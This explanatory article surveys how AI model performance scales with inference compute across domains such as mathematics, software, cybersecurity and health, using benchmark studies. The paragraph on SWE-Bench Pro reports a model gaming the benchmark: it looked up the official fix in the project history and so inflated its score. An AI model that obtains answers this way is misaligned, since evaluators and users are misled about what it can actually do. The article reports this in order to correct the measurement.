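# How much AI capability depends on inference compute in different kinds of task

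## What is inference compute, and how is a task's dependence on it measured?

Inference compute is the computation that a trained AI model uses while it works on a task. Training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, fixes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Each later run of the model takes further computation. For a long time, the length of the answer largely determined how much. Now a user or developer can adjust the amount, so the same model with the same weights can answer a question in seconds or work on it for hours. Researchers call using more inference compute to get better results test-time scaling. How much the results improve depends heavily on the task, and measuring this dependence takes some care over what to count and what to plot.

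### Tokens and reasoning

The usual unit is the token, the piece of text that a model reads or writes in one step. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens of English make about 75 words. So 10,000 tokens is the length of a long magazine article, and a million tokens is longer than *War and Peace*.

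A model runs a fresh calculation for each token it writes, so twice as many tokens means roughly twice the computation. Token counts are a crude proxy for compute, because a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model, and different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. They work best for comparing runs of the same model.

Extra tokens can help because a model writes one token at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes input for the next token. It can therefore use its own text as scratch paper. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models a few solved problems to imitate. In one test problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they also showed the working,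 it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Including the working more than doubled the scores of the largest models in the study on a standard set of school word problems. It helped very little on single-step problems, and sometimes lowered scores.

The same researchers also had the model write a row of dots, as long as the equation it needed, before answering. The dots supplied extra computation without any working, and the score was about the same as when the model answered directly. At least for those models, the benefit of writing out the working came from the content of the tokens rather than their number.

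A reasoning model is trained to write out its working without examples to copy. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, brought the approach to wide attention. OpenAI trained it to produce and refine long chains of working through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 averaged 74% on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. o1's accuracy also kept rising as OpenAI allowed more computation per question.

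According to OpenAI, current models may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens to work through a problem. Users of its API do not see these reasoning tokens but pay for them as output. They can influence the number of tokens with an effort setting that ranges from "none" to "max", though some models accept only part of that range.

### Three ways to spend more

A model can use more inference compute on a task by reasoning for longer, attempting the same question several times, or taking more steps with tools. In each tool step, the model runs a command or a search, reads the result, and decides what to do next. A model working in such a loop is called an agent.

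Serial scaling extends a single attempt through longer reasoning or more tool steps, so the model can build on what it has found and repair its mistakes. Parallel scaling uses separate attempts that each start fresh, which helps if the first approach was bad, but a person or program then has to choose a single answer. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) splits the parallel gain into coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is right, and the quality of the selection. The o1 results illustrate both. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised the exam score from 74% to 83%, and using a trained scoring model to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

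With a fixed total token budget, making more attempts leaves fewer tokens for each one. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) divided the same number of tokens among one, two, five or ten attempts. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, ten short attempts did better than one long attempt only when the total reached nine or ten million tokens. Below that, each short attempt had too few tokens to make progress.

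Scores therefore need labels giving the number of attempts allowed. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports both for Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 small programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. The higher figure assumes there is a way to pick out a working program from the hundred, such as the automatic tests used in that study.

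Pass@k also does not measure consistency, so a model can score highly and still be too unreliable to use unsupervised. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on elementary questions of a kind people typically solve in about a minute, grouped in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. In every family, at least one of their 16 attempts succeeded, but on average they got all 16 right in only 85.8% of families.

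### The scaling curve

A scaling curve plots a model's score on a set of tasks against the inference compute it is allowed. The compute axis is nearly always logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the number of tokens by ten.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), build their curves from long runs. For each run *i* they record its final credited score, *s*ᵢ, and the number of tokens, κᵢ, at which the run first reached that score. The run counts as zero before that point and as *s*ᵢ from then on. The height of the curve at a budget of *t* tokens is the average over all N runs:

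S(t) = (1/N) × Σ *s*ᵢ · [κᵢ ≤ t]

The bracket equals 1 if the run had solved the task within *t* tokens and 0 if it had not. A curve built this way can never fall, because it generously credits a run with its best answer even if the model later replaces it with a worse one. When the researchers instead scored only the first or the last answer in runs without feedback, solve rates dropped on most of their benchmarks.

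The other common method is to run the model from the start at each budget or effort setting. Scores measured this way can fall as the budget or effort rises, so the method can show when extra reasoning hurts performance. The two methods can give different results, because a model told it has 10,000 tokens may approach the task differently from one that has used 10,000 tokens of a million-token budget.

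One important feature of the curve is its left-hand end, which shows the model's score at the smallest budget, with little or no working. This score also limits how much more compute can add, because a model that starts at 90% can gain at most ten percentage points.

The compute floor is the least inference compute with which a given model can complete a given task. On a single task, the success rate is zero below the floor and then jumps. A benchmark mixes tasks with different floors, so its score tends to rise smoothly as larger budgets bring more tasks within reach. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a high floor for a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model the institute tested could finish it on fewer than 30 million tokens. A measured floor like this is the least compute with which anyone has observed a success, so the true floor may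 be lower, and a better model may lower it further.

The slope is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues estimate it at the right-hand edge of the curve by dividing the gain over the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀ 2, about 0.30. If a score rises by three points as the budget goes from five to ten million tokens, the slope there is about ten points per tenfold increase. This estimate applies only to that part of the curve, since the same curve may be steep at 10,000 tokens and nearly level at a million.

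The level part of the curve is the plateau, where further compute adds almost nothing. McFadyen and colleagues use a working threshold of less than one point gained per tenfold increase in compute. A plateau near 100% usually means that the test has too few unsolved questions left to show further improvement. A plateau at 40% is harder to interpret. The model may have reached its limit, but a time limit, a cap on the number of turns or poor handling of long transcripts can also flatten the curve. If the curve is still rising where the measurement stops, AISI stresses that the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

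### Some reasoning against none, more against some

Claims that reasoning does or doesn't help with a task often conflate adding reasoning where there was none with increasing the amount. The two changes can have very different effects for the same model on the same task.

Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, made both comparisons with Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic. The model faced 1,200 simulated laboratory decisions about whether to accept a sample, reject it or keep working on it. The researchers measured regret, the difference in expected payoff between the model's choice and the best possible one, on a scale where accepting a good sample earns 1 and accepting a bad one loses 1. Average regret fell from 0.268 with reasoning switched off to 0.057 with reasoning at low effort. Medium and high effort brought no detectable further gain, and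 the margins of error leave room for a change of only about 0.02 either way.

Even when the data are reported correctly, these decisions can appear to depend heavily on inference compute if a study compares only "off" with "on", and hardly at all if it compares only "low" with "high".

Kelly and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast model from Google, got all 16 attempts right in 8.0% of question families with no reasoning tokens and in 44.7% at high effort. Low effort was enough to achieve 78% of that gain.

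The early landmarks differ in the same way. The apples experiment compared working with no working, while OpenAI's plot for o1 compared more working with less. The second comparison is usually the relevant one for judging the effect of a compute limit, because almost any limit that anyone would seriously propose leaves room for some reasoning. The first is also becoming harder to run on the newest systems. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that set its reasoning effort to "none".

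### What a cap does

A compute cap limits how much inference compute a model may use on a task before it must stop. OpenAI's interface lets developers set a maximum number of output tokens, and a model that reaches the maximum stops immediately, possibly before it has written any visible answer. Anthropic offers a similar hard limit on each request and a softer one for agents. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes the softer limit as a running countdown that covers all the requests in a job, so that the model can pace itself and finish in an orderly way. The countdown is advisory, and the model sometimes exceeds the budget.

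Any token cap needs a rule for which tokens count. In an example from Anthropic, a model doing a small security audit generates 15,000 tokens and reads 4,000 tokens of tool results, so 19,000 tokens count towards its task budget. But an agent's software resends the whole conversation with every request, and the total sent and generated is nearly 36,000 tokens. The run is therefore under a 20,000-token cap by the first count and well over it by the second.

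A cap removes value unevenly. Barazandeh and colleagues also imposed a 2.1-second deadline, which limits reasoning much as a token cap does. The answers that missed the deadline were worth about five times as much as those that met it, because the model tended to take longest where its reasoning helped most.

Suppose a model takes two 100-question tests, A and B, and scores 40% on both when it uses 10,000 tokens per question. With more tokens, its score on A stays at 40%, while its score on B rises by 15 percentage points for every tenfold increase in tokens.

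| Tokens allowed per question | Test A (invented) | Test B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 40% | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 40% | 70% |

With a cap of 10,000 tokens, the model scores 40% on both tests, and an evaluator who stopped there would have no reason to treat them differently. Raising the cap to 1,000,000 tokens leaves the score on A at 40% but lifts the score on B to 70%, so the lower cap was reducing the score on B by at least 30 points. The higher cap may still limit the score on B, depending on how the curve continues beyond it. If the slope stayed the same, the model would score 85% on B at ten million tokens, 15 points more than at the cap. The slope can't stay the same indefinitely, because the score would reach 100% at 100 million tokens.

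Later gains on B also take more compute than earlier ones. The first 15 points take up to 90,000 extra tokens per question, and the next 15 take up to 900,000 more.

A's questions may still require reasoning even though its line is flat. The model might score 10% on A with no reasoning and 40% after 500 tokens, and the line would still be flat because both caps allow at least 500 tokens.

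## How large are the differences when the same models are tested across domains?

Real benchmarks differ about as much as the invented tests A and B. Showing this requires keeping the models, the surrounding software and the rules the same while the subject changes. Otherwise, a steeper curve may only reflect a better model or a more generous set-up. Few studies do this over a wide range of budgets, and the broadest is by McFadyen and colleagues.

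### One method for seven benchmarks

The main experiment covers six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. McFadyen and colleagues ran each model ten times per task on the same five benchmarks, for nearly 24,000 runs in total. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer it submitted was right. The results below pool both halves unless noted otherwise.

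Every run used the same scaffold, the software that gives a model its task, carries out its commands and returns the results. When a transcript passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier turns with the model's summary of them so the run could continue. A model could submit up to 999 answers, but a second model ended the run if three answers in a row were essentially the same, to prevent endless loops.

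The five main benchmarks, with the number of tasks and the most tokens a run could use, were:

- **TerminalBench 2.0** (86 tasks, 10 million tokens): complete a technical job by typing commands into a computer terminal.
- **SWE-Bench Pro** (100 tasks, 30 million): change the code of a real software project so that its tests pass.
- **FrontierMath** (12 problems, 10 million): solve an expert-level mathematics problem and submit the answer as a short program.
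- **Humanity's Last Exam** (100 questions, 5 million): answer an expert-written academic question without tools. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by guessing repeatedly.
- **HealthBench Hard** (100 conversations, 10 million): reply to someone with a health question. Another model grades the reply against a list of criteria that physicians wrote.

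The study also reuses AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity tests, which followed nearly the same method but with a different set of models:

- **Capture-the-flag tasks** (71 tasks, 50 million tokens, ten models): break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text.
- **The Last Ones** (one task, 100 million tokens, five models): carry out the simulated 20-hour cyberattack mentioned earlier, which takes 32 steps through a company network.

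For the main five, McFadyen and colleagues worked out how many tokens published evaluations usually allow, converting time and turn limits where necessary. They then measured how much the score rose between that budget and the full one.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Full budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 ± 10.4 |
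| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 ± 0.4 |

The gains aren't directly comparable because the budgets grew by very different factors. HealthBench's budget rose more than 600-fold and scores barely improved, which is good evidence of a flat curve. TerminalBench's budget rose by little more than a third, so its small gain doesn't show that the curve is flat. AISI puts the gain on the two software benchmarks at about 25% when measured from one million tokens.

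FrontierMath's figure is also fragile because it comes from only twelve problems. Each is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain of 11.7 points is less than one and a half problems. The problems are also public, and the newer models may have been trained on them. The result fits with other evidence that more compute helps with hard mathematics, but I wouldn't be surprised if a larger set gave a gain half or twice the size.

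### Where the curves flatten

Scores level off earliest on HealthBench, where all six models reach the study's threshold for a plateau within 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, no model plateaus before 64,000 tokens, and most plateau between that point and the five-million-token cap. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 plateau early, while the later models mostly keep improving up to ten million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro shows no clear pattern, and the scores still rising at 30 million tokens look close to their limit.

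Scores on TerminalBench were still rising for all six models at ten million tokens, and scores on the capture-the-flag tasks were still rising for all ten models at 50 million. AISI reports that models solved about 8% of its capture-the-flag tasks only after using at least ten million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still gaining at 100 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off, probably because it was too weak to get further. The much stronger Claude Mythos Preview also levelled off, probably because it had already completed most of the attack.

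The models did not always use all the tokens they were allowed. In the runs without feedback, every HealthBench run and 98% of those on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model kept giving the same answer. On TerminalBench, 34% of such runs used up their tokens. The flat HealthBench curve therefore shows that the models soon stopped producing different replies, but not what they would achieve with ten million tokens of new work.

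The benchmarks rank differently when the compute is divided among separate attempts. McFadyen and colleagues split the full budget among ten runs and counted a success if any run succeeded. The success rate rose from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where success meant a reply that scored above the median, and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. It rose by six points on TerminalBench and by only three on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. However, picking the best of the ten attempts is much harder for a health reply than for a program with tests.

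The way the study builds its curves also prevents them from falling. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) allowed for falls by starting each agent afresh at every budget and telling it to carry on whenever it tried to stop. Across search, coding, reasoning and tool use, the five models in this experiment mostly improved at first and then levelled off or got worse. Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, improved on search tasks only until its transcript reached 112,000 tokens. This is a harsh test, since an agent that already has the right answer can't improve it by continuing, but can make it worse. The budgets also measure the length of the transcript rather than all the tokens processed, so they aren't directly comparable with those of McFadyen and colleagues.

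Scores sometimes fall by chance when a model's effort setting is raised. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at several effort settings. When they raised OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol from high to extra-high effort on a newer version of TerminalBench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. Every model failed at least one task at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest. But the researchers ran each task only once per setting, and when they repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals were about as common as chance would predict. A difference of three tasks is therefore very weak evidence of a real change in performance.

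The same researchers found a more serious problem with SWE-Bench Pro. Its original files can include the project's history, which contains the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol looked up that fix in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score at extra-high effort dropped from 77% to 59%. Some of the apparent benefit of extra compute on this benchmark may therefore come from looking up the answer.

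### The same model at low and high effort

Many everyday uses of a model involve far fewer tokens than the budgets in the AISI study. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers this lower range. It lists scores in many domains for two models with downloadable weights, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On four of the benchmarks, the larger model scores close to 50% at low effort, so it has about the same room to improve on each.

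| Benchmark | Low | Medium | High | Gain, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics, no tools) | 50.4 | 80.0 | 92.5 | +42.1 |
| Tau-Bench Retail (customer service) | 49.4 | 62.0 | 67.8 | +18.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 47.9 | 52.6 | 62.4 | +14.5 |
| HealthBench (health conversations) | 53.0 | 55.9 | 57.6 | +4.6 |

The gain on AIME, a math qualifying exam, is nine times the gain on HealthBench, and the starting scores can't explain the difference. The smaller model also gains most on AIME (54.6 points) and least on HealthBench (2.1 points).

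The larger model also scores 13 points higher than the smaller one on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and nearly three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam (14.9% versus 5.2%). On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, it scores only about 4 points higher (90.0% versus 85.9%), but the largest possible gain was about 14 points.

Extra compute does improve results on health questions somewhat at the low end of the scale. In *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, both gpt-oss models also did better at high effort than at medium. A small early gain is compatible with the flat curve in the AISI study, because all the models in that study ran at high effort from the start.

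### Planning, puzzles and navigation

Many kinds of problem outside mathematics, code and health also seem to need careful thought. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on eight kinds of task, including scheduling, mazes and two classic computing puzzles. Five were reasoning models, such as o1 and DeepSeek R1, and four were conventional models, such as GPT-4o. The conventional models also wrote out their working but could use no more than 4,096 tokens. Because the comparison is between different models, differences in training account for an unknown share of the gaps in their scores.

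The gaps are largest on the two puzzles, which are NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast on every case as the puzzles grow. In 3SAT, the model must set variables to true or false so that a set of conditions all hold. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 96.1% of these puzzles, o1 88.9% and DeepSeek R1 81.3%, while the conventional Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 12.9%. In the travelling salesman problem, the model must find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. On this problem, o3-mini scored 56.4%, and the best conventional model, again Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 13.4%. Its reasoning successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 47.7%.

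The researchers suggest that models do better on 3SAT because they can easily check a proposed solution against the conditions. Checking that a route is the shortest possible is as hard as finding it.

The reasoning models also did better at scheduling. The task was to find a meeting time that satisfied everyone's availability, time zones, priorities and need for breaks. Three of the reasoning models got at least 80% of cases fully right, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B stayed below 50%. Most models met at least 70% of the individual constraints, so the conventional ones often failed by missing only a few. But o3-mini, the best model on both puzzles, did relatively badly at scheduling.

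Results were most uneven on navigation tasks. On questions about a small maze drawn in text, o1 and o3-mini scored about 80%, while every other model scored between 40% and 50%. DeepSeek R1 reasoned at greater length than the conventional Llama 3.1 405B but scored lower. On questions about the relative positions of places on a map, o1 led with 83.8%, but scores were fairly close, and the reasoning model Gemini 2 Flash Thinking did no better than the conventional models.

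Balachandran and colleagues also estimated how much of the reasoning models' lead a conventional model could make up with repeated attempts. They compared the weakest model's best of five attempts with the strongest model's average single attempt. The strongest model was still almost 35 points ahead on the travelling salesman problem and about 20 on the maze, but only 5.5 on the map questions and 3.5 on GPQA. On the map questions and GPQA, at least one of a conventional model's five attempts was usually right.

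Making many more attempts helped much more on small puzzles than on large ones. With up to 256 calls per problem and a perfect checker to identify any successful attempt, GPT-4o's score on travelling salesman problems rose from 42% to 95% on an easy set but barely improved on a hard set.

### The older finding about mathematics

Before reasoning models became common, the standard source on where reasoning helps was *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024). Chain of thought (CoT) is the written working that Wei and colleagues had tested. The researchers searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared answers with and without it. On average, chain of thought added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracing a path through a network, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In all other categories together, it raised the average score only from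 56.1 to 56.8.

The paper's own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same split. Having models write out their reasoning added as much as 66.9 points on a set of school mathematics problems and almost nothing on questions about common sense or reading comprehension. On MMLU, up to 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

To find out why, Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out. They had models write a formal plan for each problem, which for mathematics problems was a short program. On many of the datasets, answering straight from the plan brought only a minor part of the gain, and most of it came from working through the plan step by step. Having ordinary software execute the plan usually worked better still. This suggests that written working helps mainly because it lets a model keep track of a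 long calculation.

These models wrote out their working because they were prompted to, and the study compared some working with none. Training models to reason has since made the benefit more dependable. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tests both prompted models and models trained to reason on predicting which research ideas will succeed, a task very different from algebra. Prompting the older Llama 3.1 to reason before answering lowered its accuracy from 30.0% to 27.4%. The reasoning version of Qwen3 beat the ordinary version by about five points, and GPT-5 improved with each increase in its thinking budget, though by less each time.

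Tasks that gain from more inference compute now also include scheduling, customer service and work in a terminal. Most of these still involve tracking many explicit steps or constraints, so the 2024 explanation has held up better than the short list of subjects. It also fits the GPQA results of Balachandran and colleagues. The reasoning models they tested scored over 25 points higher in physics, where many questions need several small calculations, than in chemistry or biology. The models used more tokens on chemistry questions than on physics questions but still scored lower on them.

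Later work also supports the other half of the 2024 finding. According to *Post-Reasoning* (2026), the OptimalThinkingBench benchmark contains 72 domains in which reasoning brings little or no benefit, with simple factual questions a typical case. The evidence on social reasoning is less settled. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary models from the same series on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. The reasoning models did better on one test, but they did worse in every comparison on a second and in most comparisons on a third.

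### Gains by domain

The table compares the main results. "Effort" means the change from low to high effort in gpt-oss-120b. The evidence ratings are judgements about how well the evidence supports the size of the gain, not only its direction.

| Domain | Size of gain | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | +42 points from effort | Strong: same weights throughout, and the smaller model gains even more |
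| Research-level mathematics | +12 points from 1 to 10 million tokens | Weak: twelve public problems and a wide error range |
| Logic puzzles and scheduling | Often 30 points or more between conventional and reasoning models | Moderate: large gaps, but between different and now old models |
| Software and terminal work | +14 points from effort; about +1 or less beyond already large budgets | Moderate: automatic tests, but leaked answers affect SWE-Bench Pro |
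| Cybersecurity | Still rising at 50 million tokens in all ten models | Moderate: clear direction, but from one institute's tests and only with feedback |
| Customer service | +7 to +18 points from effort | Limited: one model family |
| Expert academic questions | +12 points from 64,000 to 5 million tokens; +10 to +13 from effort | Moderate: several sources agree, but the error range is wide and the subjects are mixed |
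| Navigation and maps | From nothing to about 30 points between models | Weak: the result depends heavily on the model |
| Health conversations | +5 points from effort; +0.3 from 16,000 to 10 million tokens | Moderate: six models agree, but most runs ended long before the cap |
| Broad academic knowledge | +4 points from effort | Limited: scores were already near the top |
| Social reasoning | No consistent gain | Limited: three tests that disagree |

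## Why does it matter whether an answer can be checked?

The largest gains from extra inference compute so far have been in mathematics, logic puzzles and software, and the smallest in health advice and social reasoning. The leading explanation is that extra compute helps when checking an answer is easier, or more reliable, than producing one. A completed sudoku, for example, takes a minute to check but much longer to solve. A model that can tell good answers from bad can make many attempts and discard the failures, or notice a mistake halfway through a long attempt and go back. Without that ability, a model mostly uses extra tokens to generate more candidate answers, with no good way to choose among them.

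McFadyen and colleagues suggest that a task's subject matters less than whether the task gives the model a chance to search, revise and test its own work.

A verifier is anything that judges whether an answer is right. It may be a unit test, which runs a program and compares its output with the expected result; a proof checker, which confirms every step of a formal proof; or another language model. Verifiers differ greatly in how often they accept a wrong answer, and that error rate matters more than almost anything else.

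### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model has probability *p* of solving a certain problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − *p* and fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 1%, the chance of a hundred failures in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success (pass@100) is 63%. With three hundred attempts, that chance rises to 95%. If *p* is 0.1%, the model needs a thousand attempts to reach 63%.

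The formula applies to one problem at a time and gives the wrong answer for a benchmark average. If a model solves half of the problems 2% of the time and the other half never, its average success rate is 1%, but its pass@100 is 43% and can never exceed 50%. Researchers therefore estimate pass@k separately for each problem. They draw *N* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and work out the chance that a random *k* of the *N* would include at least one of them:

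1 − C(*N* − *c*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The simpler formula gives results that are too low on average when the observed success rate *c*/*N* is put into it.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how many problems models could solve when given up to 10,000 attempts at each. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software repair tasks, an open model from DeepSeek solved 15.9% of tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. The very small Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of programming contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

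The share of problems solved often rose by a similar amount for each tenfold increase in attempts. This can happen because a problem with success rate *p* typically takes around 1/*p* attempts, so a benchmark whose problems have success rates from one in ten to one in ten thousand keeps yielding new solutions as attempts increase from ten to ten thousand. But the Pythia models, an older family with less training on code, solved none of the contest problems even after 10,000 attempts, so a perfect checker would have had no correct solution to accept.

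### What a faulty checker costs

To benefit from a high pass@k, someone has to know which attempt was right.

If the earlier model with a 1% success rate is paired with a checker that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, then out of 10,000 attempts the checker accepts all 100 right answers and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. An accepted answer is therefore right 100 times in 595, or 17% of the time. More attempts don't change this figure, because right and wrong accepted answers grow in the same proportion. After a hundred attempts the model almost always has an accepted answer, but that answer is right only 17% of the time. With a perfect checker, the model would have a right answer 63% of the time after the same number of attempts.

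If *f* is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, the chance that an accepted answer is right is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Even this checker is useful, because it raises the success rate from 1% to 17%. But nearly all of the improvement comes within about fifty attempts. The table gives the maximum success rate for other combinations.

| Success rate of one attempt | Checker accepts 5% of wrong answers | Accepts 1% | Accepts 0.1% |
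|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

Harder problems need a better checker because the model produces right answers to them less often. The checker's rate of accepting wrong answers must be well below the model's rate of producing right ones, so a checker that is adequate for easy problems can be nearly useless for hard ones.

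Rejecting right answers does less damage than accepting wrong ones. A checker that never accepts a wrong answer but rejects half of the right ones only means the model needs about twice as many attempts. Running a faulty checker twice can help a lot, but only if its errors are independent. Two checks would then let through 0.25% of wrong answers instead of 5%, and the share of accepted answers that are right would rise from 17% to 80%. But a set of tests that lacks the crucial test will pass the same bad program every time.

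In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this ceiling in real programs. They used the small programming problems that OpenAI had used to test Codex. They counted a program as accepted if it passed the original tests, and as correct if it also passed a much larger hidden set. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. For some of them, even an accepted program was less likely to be correct than GPT-4o's first attempt, so they could not have matched GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy with any number of attempts.

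Stroebl and his co-authors then added a penalty for accepting a wrong program. When the penalty was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with free compute. More attempts did harm because the easy problems were solved early, and accepted programs for the remaining hard problems were more likely to be wrong. So the 17% in the example stays constant for a single problem, but the equivalent figure for a mixed set of problems gets worse as attempts accumulate. The decline was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gradual for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain why.

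### Defining the generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the idea that checking is easier than producing into something measurable. Let *f* be the model that generates answers and *J*(*f*) the average score of an answer drawn from it. A verifier *g* rates each answer, and a rule *w* turns the ratings into weights, for example by keeping answers above a threshold and dropping the rest. Write *f*[*w*(*g*)] for the answers that remain after this reweighting. The generation–verification gap is

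gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*w*(*g*)]) − *J*(*f*)

The gap is how much filtering improves the average answer. In the example above, the gap is 16 percentage points with the faulty checker and would be 99 with a perfect one. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain only one point, so there is also a relative version, which divides the improvement on each problem by the largest improvement possible.

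This is a stricter measure than a model's general accuracy at marking answers. A model could mark answers from other sources accurately and still have no gap on its own answers, because it marks its own mistakes as correct.

Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per problem from open models of various sizes and had a model judge each one. On trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model was right 41% of the time, and filtering the answers by these judgments added less than one percentage point for any model in that series. They argue that a model either learned the fact or didn't, so judging an answer draws on the same knowledge as giving one. On small four-by-four sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy from 9% to 26%, but did nothing for the three smaller ones.

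Checking a sudoku is in theory far easier than solving one, but the smaller models still couldn't check one. The gap between solving and checking therefore depends on the model as well as the task. When one model checks another's answers, the gap depends on both models. In mathematics, a stronger verifier widened the gap, while a stronger generator narrowed it because its mistakes were harder to spot.

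### How well do models check answers?

Many tasks have no unit tests or proof checker, so answers have to be checked by another model or by a vote. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) reports that methods that use a verifier outperform those that don't by a wider margin as compute increases.

Early methods for picking out the right answer gained little from extra attempts. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer competition-style mathematics problems and raised the number of attempts at each from 100 to 10,000. The share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But the share with a right final answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, even using the best of three ways to choose it: a vote for the most common answer, a trained scoring model, and a mixture of the two. Voting was bound to stop improving,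 because a right answer that turns up once in a hundred attempts rarely wins.

A better checker would have had valid reasoning to detect, though. Brown and colleagues read 105 worked solutions with right answers to simpler school problems and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, so most of those answers were not lucky guesses.

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reached a harsher conclusion about voting. The researchers tested five ways of pooling answers, and none consistently beat a single answer. They collected 25 answers per question from each of five open models, on yes-or-no questions about common sense, general facts, expert subjects and future events. Pooling works when errors are independent and cancel out, but the models tended to make the same errors. Some pairs of models agreed more often than chance even when they had to pick A,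 B, C or D in response to a string of random characters, which had no right answer.

The result is solid for yes-or-no questions, but those are an unfavourable case for voting, although the paper argues that they are the easiest setting for pooling. With only two options, all the wrong answers are the same, so voting helps only on questions the model gets right more than half the time. On the expert questions, the models' accuracy was 5.7%. When the answer is an open-ended number, wrong answers can differ from one another, and a right answer that appears in 30% of attempts can easily win. This is presumably why a vote among 64 attempts added nine points to o1's mathematics score without a checker. Voting is a decent substitute for verification when a question has many possible wrong answers, but a poor one in general.

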